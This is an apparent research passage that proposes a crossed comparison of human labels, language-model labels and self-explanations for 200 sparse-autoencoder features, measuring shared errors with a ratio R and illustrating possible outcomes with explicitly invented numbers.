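If two descriptions agree because their writers share habits, a writer with different habits should disagree more often. The easiest way to test this is to use a labeller from another model family. When van der Ben and colleagues replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as the labeller, features kept fairly similar detection scores, with an ICC of 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Apertus. The two labellers tended to do well and badly on the same features, but both are language models, so the result doesn't show whether the features they did badly on are hard for everyone or only for language models.

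Han and colleagues say that different language models often explain the same feature differently, which they regard as a problem. These differences are useful for detecting shared errors, as long as someone tests the competing descriptions. Rerunning the same model is much less informative. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 gave Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's steered feature the same nine-word label, even though the model's settings allowed varied answers.

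Replacing the language model with human labellers is a larger change. The labellers need the same passages and instructions as the model, since otherwise differences between the labels could come from those. People with varied backgrounds would be best, because several English-speaking programmers might share blind spots too. This test can expose habits of description that language models share with each other but not with people. It would miss habits that models have learned from people and errors that come from the passages.

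Researchers can also train a verbalizer on facts that the target was not trained on, as Millicent Li and colleagues did with facts about imaginary people. For the shipping example, they could train two copies of a verbalizer, one on texts that define demurrage correctly and one on texts that call it a customs duty. Both copies would describe the same direction from the unchanged target. If only the second mentioned taxes, that mention would have come from the verbalizer. This test would expose shared factual mistakes, but not a preference for familiar phrases that both copies retained.

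### A crossed comparison on 200 features

The design proposed below combines these tests. It compares two labellers and two self-explanation methods against a record of where each feature fires. No published study appears to have run the full comparison.

The researchers would choose 200 features from one SAE and leave out those that hardly ever fire. Half would pass Liu and Deng's criteria for a coherent group of tokens and half would not, so that easy features don't hide what happens on hard ones. Each feature would then receive four descriptions:

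- A language model writes a label from 40 passages spread across the feature's range of strengths.
- A person writes a label from the same 40 passages, under the same instructions.
- The untrained target model explains the feature's direction, inserted at a scale that a fixed rule selects.
- A copy of the target explains the same direction after training on the language model's labels for other features.

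The non-verbal test uses 40 new passages per feature. Ten activate the feature strongly, ten moderately and ten weakly, and ten are near misses that don't activate it. A program would choose the near misses by their similarity to the passages that do, without using any description, so the writers' blind spots can't limit what the test covers.

A reader who doesn't know where a description came from then uses it to predict which passages the feature fires on. The target's real activations show which predictions are wrong. Four descriptions and 8,000 passages require 32,000 judgements, so a language model from outside the comparison would have to make most of them. People should repeat perhaps a tenth, in case the model favours descriptions written in its own style.

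The main result is how often two descriptions are wrong about the same passage, compared with what we would expect if their errors were independent:

$$R(X,Y) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \text{ both wrong})}{P(X \text{ wrong})\,P(Y \text{ wrong})}.$$

A value of 1 means the errors are independent, and a higher value means they coincide more often than independent errors would. Each prediction is either "fires" or "doesn't fire", so two wrong predictions about the same passage are always the same mistake, and no judge has to decide whether two phrases match.

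Suppose the machine label and the human label are each wrong on 25% of passages, and the untrained self-explanation is wrong on 30%. If the errors were independent, each label would be wrong at the same time as the self-explanation on 7.5% of passages. The table gives three possible results, with invented numbers.

| Machine label and self-explanation both wrong | Human label and self-explanation both wrong | Values of $R$ | Interpretation |
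|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 7.5% | 1.0 and 1.0 | Errors are independent, which counts against shared bias |
| 12% | 12% | 1.6 and 1.6 | Some passages are hard for every writer, which counts against a bias specific to language models |
| 18% | 12% | 2.4 and 1.6 | The two language models share errors that people don't, which indicates shared bias |

Comparing the trained self-explanation with the untrained one distinguishes inherited errors from habits the models already shared. If the trained one shares errors with the machine label much more often than the untrained one does, but shares errors with the human label no more often, the extra shared errors probably came from training on labels. If both share errors with the machine label equally often, training can't be the main cause of those errors.

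To make the results easier to trust, the researchers should repeat the test with at least three draws of passages, given how much scores vary between draws. They should also include shuffled descriptions to measure how much overlap comes from the reader's mistakes. Finally, they should calculate uncertainty from the 200 features, not the 8,000 passages, because passages for the same feature tend to produce the same errors. If 15% of features showed a shared mistake, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 20%, so the test could detect a large bias but not a small one.

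Even a clear result would not separate ordinary difficulty from a preference for familiar descriptions that people and language models may share. The comparison also tests only where a feature fires, so it would miss shared errors about the feature's effects on the output. A steering test on a subset of the features would cover some of those errors.

Published studies have already run several parts of such a test separately, including Paulo and colleagues' comparison of human and machine labels on 100 features. The easiest first step might be to have the target model explain the same 100 features. Researchers could then check whether its mistakes more closely resemble those in the language models' labels or the person's.
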